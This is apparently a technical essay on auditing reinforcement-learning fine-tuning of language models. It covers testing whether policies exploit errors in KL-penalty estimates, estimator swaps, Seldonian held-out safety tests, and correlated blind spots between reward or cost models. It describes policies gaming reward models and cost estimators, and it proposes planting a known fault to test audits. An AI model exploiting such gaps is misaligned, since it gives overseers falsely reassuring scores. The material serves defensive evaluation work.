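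A gap at one checkpoint may be a fixed error, such as an estimate that is always 0.2 nats too low. To find out whether optimization widens the gap, the auditor can train for longer, search over more candidates or change β, and measure the gap independently each time.

A lower β lets the policy drift further, perhaps to outputs where the estimator is less accurate. But it also reduces the optimizer's gain from each nat of gap, because the bonus is β times the gap. A flat result across values of β could mean that these two effects cancel, which is a reason to vary the length of training too.

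In a comparison run with β = 0, the estimate has no influence on training, so any gap between it and the true KL is a side effect of drift. If runs with the penalty have a larger gap at the same true KL, the optimizer has probably favored the kinds of drift that the estimator understates. This comparison would miss the half-sized KL estimate, because its gap depends only on how far the policy has drifted.

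The test that takes the least compute requires no training. The auditor generates 1,000 candidates, picks the one with the lowest estimated penalty among the first 10, the first 100 and all 1,000, and measures the penalty of each pick independently of the estimator. The auditor repeats this many times to average out chance. If the estimated penalties keep falling as the pool grows but the measured penalties do not, the search is selecting candidates whose penalties the estimator underestimates. However, sampling can miss errors that gradient training would reach in many small steps.

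The full version of the test takes several training runs, and more if the auditor repeats each setting to rule out chance. Smaller models need less compute. Hugging Face recommends them for debugging but warns that they may be unable to learn a complicated task. They may also be unable to learn a complicated exploit.

### Swap the estimator at a matched penalty

If an estimator causes a problem, replacing it should remove the problem. An auditor can test this by comparing policies trained with the original estimator and with a replacement. The comparison is fair only when the policies have the same true KL penalty, which using the same coefficient β does not ensure. The auditor should therefore train with several values of β for each estimator, measure the true KL independently, and compare reward and quality at equal KL.

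In a similar test, Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain KL gradient and 18 with a Rao–Blackwellized one, using values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. They identified the models for which no other model had both a higher reward and a lower KL. The Rao–Blackwellized gradient had produced 76% of these, and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. Both gradients are correct on average, so the difference is evidence about noise rather than exploitation.

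Swapping estimators cannot reveal a fault that both share, such as responses from the wrong sampler. It also takes the most compute of these tests. Amini and colleagues needed 36 training runs with a small model, and that many runs with a large one would take too much compute. Logging gradient sizes, as Ou and colleagues did, gets more information from each run, because sudden spikes suggest instability.

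### Hold out data for a final safety test

The tests so far look for the cause of a failure. A developer may also want to know whether a particular finished policy is safe enough to use. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose a method for this and call algorithms that provide such a guarantee Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A simple version has four steps:

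1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use only the first part to choose one candidate solution.
3. Use only the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's average harm.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

If δ is 5%, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a solution that breaks the limit. The split matters because the optimizer has already searched the first part of the data for solutions that look safe there, but has had no chance to fit the errors in the second part.

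UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial, calculates the upper bound as

average harm + t × standard deviation / √m

where m is the number of test cases and t depends on δ. Suppose the limit is 5%, and 15 of 500 new responses are harmful. The average is 3%, the bound is about 4.3%, and the policy passes. This formula assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption for costs between 0 and 1, but gives a bound of 8.5%, and the policy fails. With the same 3% rate, it would need about 3,750 responses to pass. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) accepts approximate bounds for this reason, since strict ones can require an impractical amount of data.

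The tutorial notes that when safety conflicts with the main goal, predictions from the first part of the data tend to be too confident that a candidate will pass, probably because of overfitting. It therefore doubles the safety margin when choosing a candidate. Another tutorial in the series, UMass' *Safety Test*, puts 40% of the data in the first part and 60% in the second, but calls this split arbitrary.

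Thomas and colleagues tested the Seldonian algorithm on insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. For comparison, a standard algorithm used past records to estimate how well each dosing policy would work and chose the one with the best estimate. Its objective penalized low blood sugar, yet it often chose policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such a policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

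*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split to language models. The guarantee covers only harm as the test measures it, so holding out data does not correct persistent errors in a learned cost model. The test cases must also resemble the prompts the policy will receive in use.

### Why repeated testing uses up the guarantee

A developer whose policy fails the test will probably change the policy and try again. If 20 unsafe policies each have a 5% chance of passing, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer can restore the overall limit of 5% by making the test strict enough to give each unsafe policy only a 0.25% chance of passing, but that makes it harder for safe policies to pass.

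*Guilt Free Data Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) explains why adapting to test results is worse than running many planned tests. Ordinary statistical guarantees apply only if the analyst chose the analysis without looking at the data. A test score contains information about the test data, so when a developer uses it to design the next policy, that policy can start to fit the data's chance errors. Using new data for each test avoids this, but 20 tests with 500 labels each need 10,000 labels.

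An easier protection is to hide the score. If the developer is told only that a policy failed, and stops when one passes, they learn very little about the test data. The 0.25% limit then works for 20 attempts even though the developer didn't choose all the policies in advance. Dwork and colleagues offer a more flexible method, the reusable holdout. When a result on the training data agrees with the held-out data, the analyst learns only that they agree. The analyst gets an estimate of the true value only when they disagree. The held-out data can then support a very large number of checks, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often.

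A held-out test takes comparatively little compute if the developer runs it once, since it needs no extra training. But it does not show why a policy failed, and it cannot repair the policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) makes the related point that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one that someone else's algorithm has already trained.

### Matching results to causes

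The table shows what each type of failure would typically produce.

| Test | Exploitation | Wrong target | Instability | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty-only run | Estimate may fall below its true minimum | Policy often still returns to the reference | Policy wanders | Normal |
| Exact check | Finds a coding fault, but may miss errors that appear only at scale | Gradient error remains with more samples | Error shrinks with more samples | Normal |
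| Independent measurement | Gap is positive and grows | Gap is often near zero | Gap changes sign | Gap is near zero, but independent quality falls |
| More pressure | Gap and training objective both rise | Policy settles at the wrong optimum | Some runs collapse and the training objective falls | Reward rises and quality falls |
| Estimator swap at matched penalty | Gap shrinks | Policy settles somewhere else | Less noisy estimator makes runs more alike | Problem remains |
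| Held-out safety test | Policy may fail despite a low estimate | Depends on where the policy settles | Result varies between runs | Policy may pass and still be poor |

Reward error is the problem most easily mistaken for exploitation of the safeguard, because the two produce similar plots. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions earned its reward from a list of grading criteria. On a separate medical test, a more trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. This gap measures error in the reward, not in a KL estimate, so an auditor would have to plot the error in the estimated penalty separately.

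A run can also have several problems at once. For example, a wrong gradient may move the policy toward outputs where a learned cost model is unreliable. Correcting the gradient would then hide the cost model's fault without removing it. The held-out test is most useful in such cases because it measures the outcome regardless of the cause.

### Could the independent estimator have the same blind spots?

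An audit is less independent when it shares inputs with the estimator it checks. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator uses a different formula from k1, but it can use the same responses and the same software to calculate their probabilities. If the reference model is a poor copy of the behavior people trust, both estimators will accurately measure the distance to the wrong model.

The same objection applies when an auditor checks one learned cost model against another. Suppose the two models' errors are jointly normal, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. If training finds responses for which the first model understates harm by 5 points, the second will understate it by 4 on average, so the auditor will see an average gap of 1 point instead of 5. Agreement between the models is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate, although a clear disagreement does show that at least one of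 them is wrong.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) finds that policies exploit whatever their particular reward model overvalues, earning what the paper calls "rent", or reward that a more trusted score does not support. A second reward model with different preferences could therefore expose the exploitation, but it might miss behavior that both models overvalue. For example, writing lists earned the most rent from one Qwen-based reward model, and other reward models also tend to favor lists.

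The auditor should choose a measurement that could not contain the suspected error. New samples are enough if the optimizer may have fitted the old ones. The auditor needs a different inference engine to check for a software mismatch, and human labels or real outcomes to check a doubtful cost model. Checking a doubtful reference model requires new evidence about the trusted behavior.

An audit measure can also lose its independence when developers use it in training. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) already uses the Rao–Blackwellized KL estimate in its training objective, so an auditor of that method would need a different check. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* includes random audits in the reward and finds that frequent audits reduce rent, but the policy is then trained against the audits too. Developers who train on an audit measure need to keep another measure out of training.

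An auditor can test the audit itself by planting a known fault. For example, the auditor could make the cost model score every response that opens with "Certainly" as harmless, train a policy against it, and see whether the tests detect the problem. If they don't, a clean result on the real system is weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the cost model. Detecting the planted fault shows that the tests can catch faults of that kind and size, but they may still miss faults that nobody has thought to plant.
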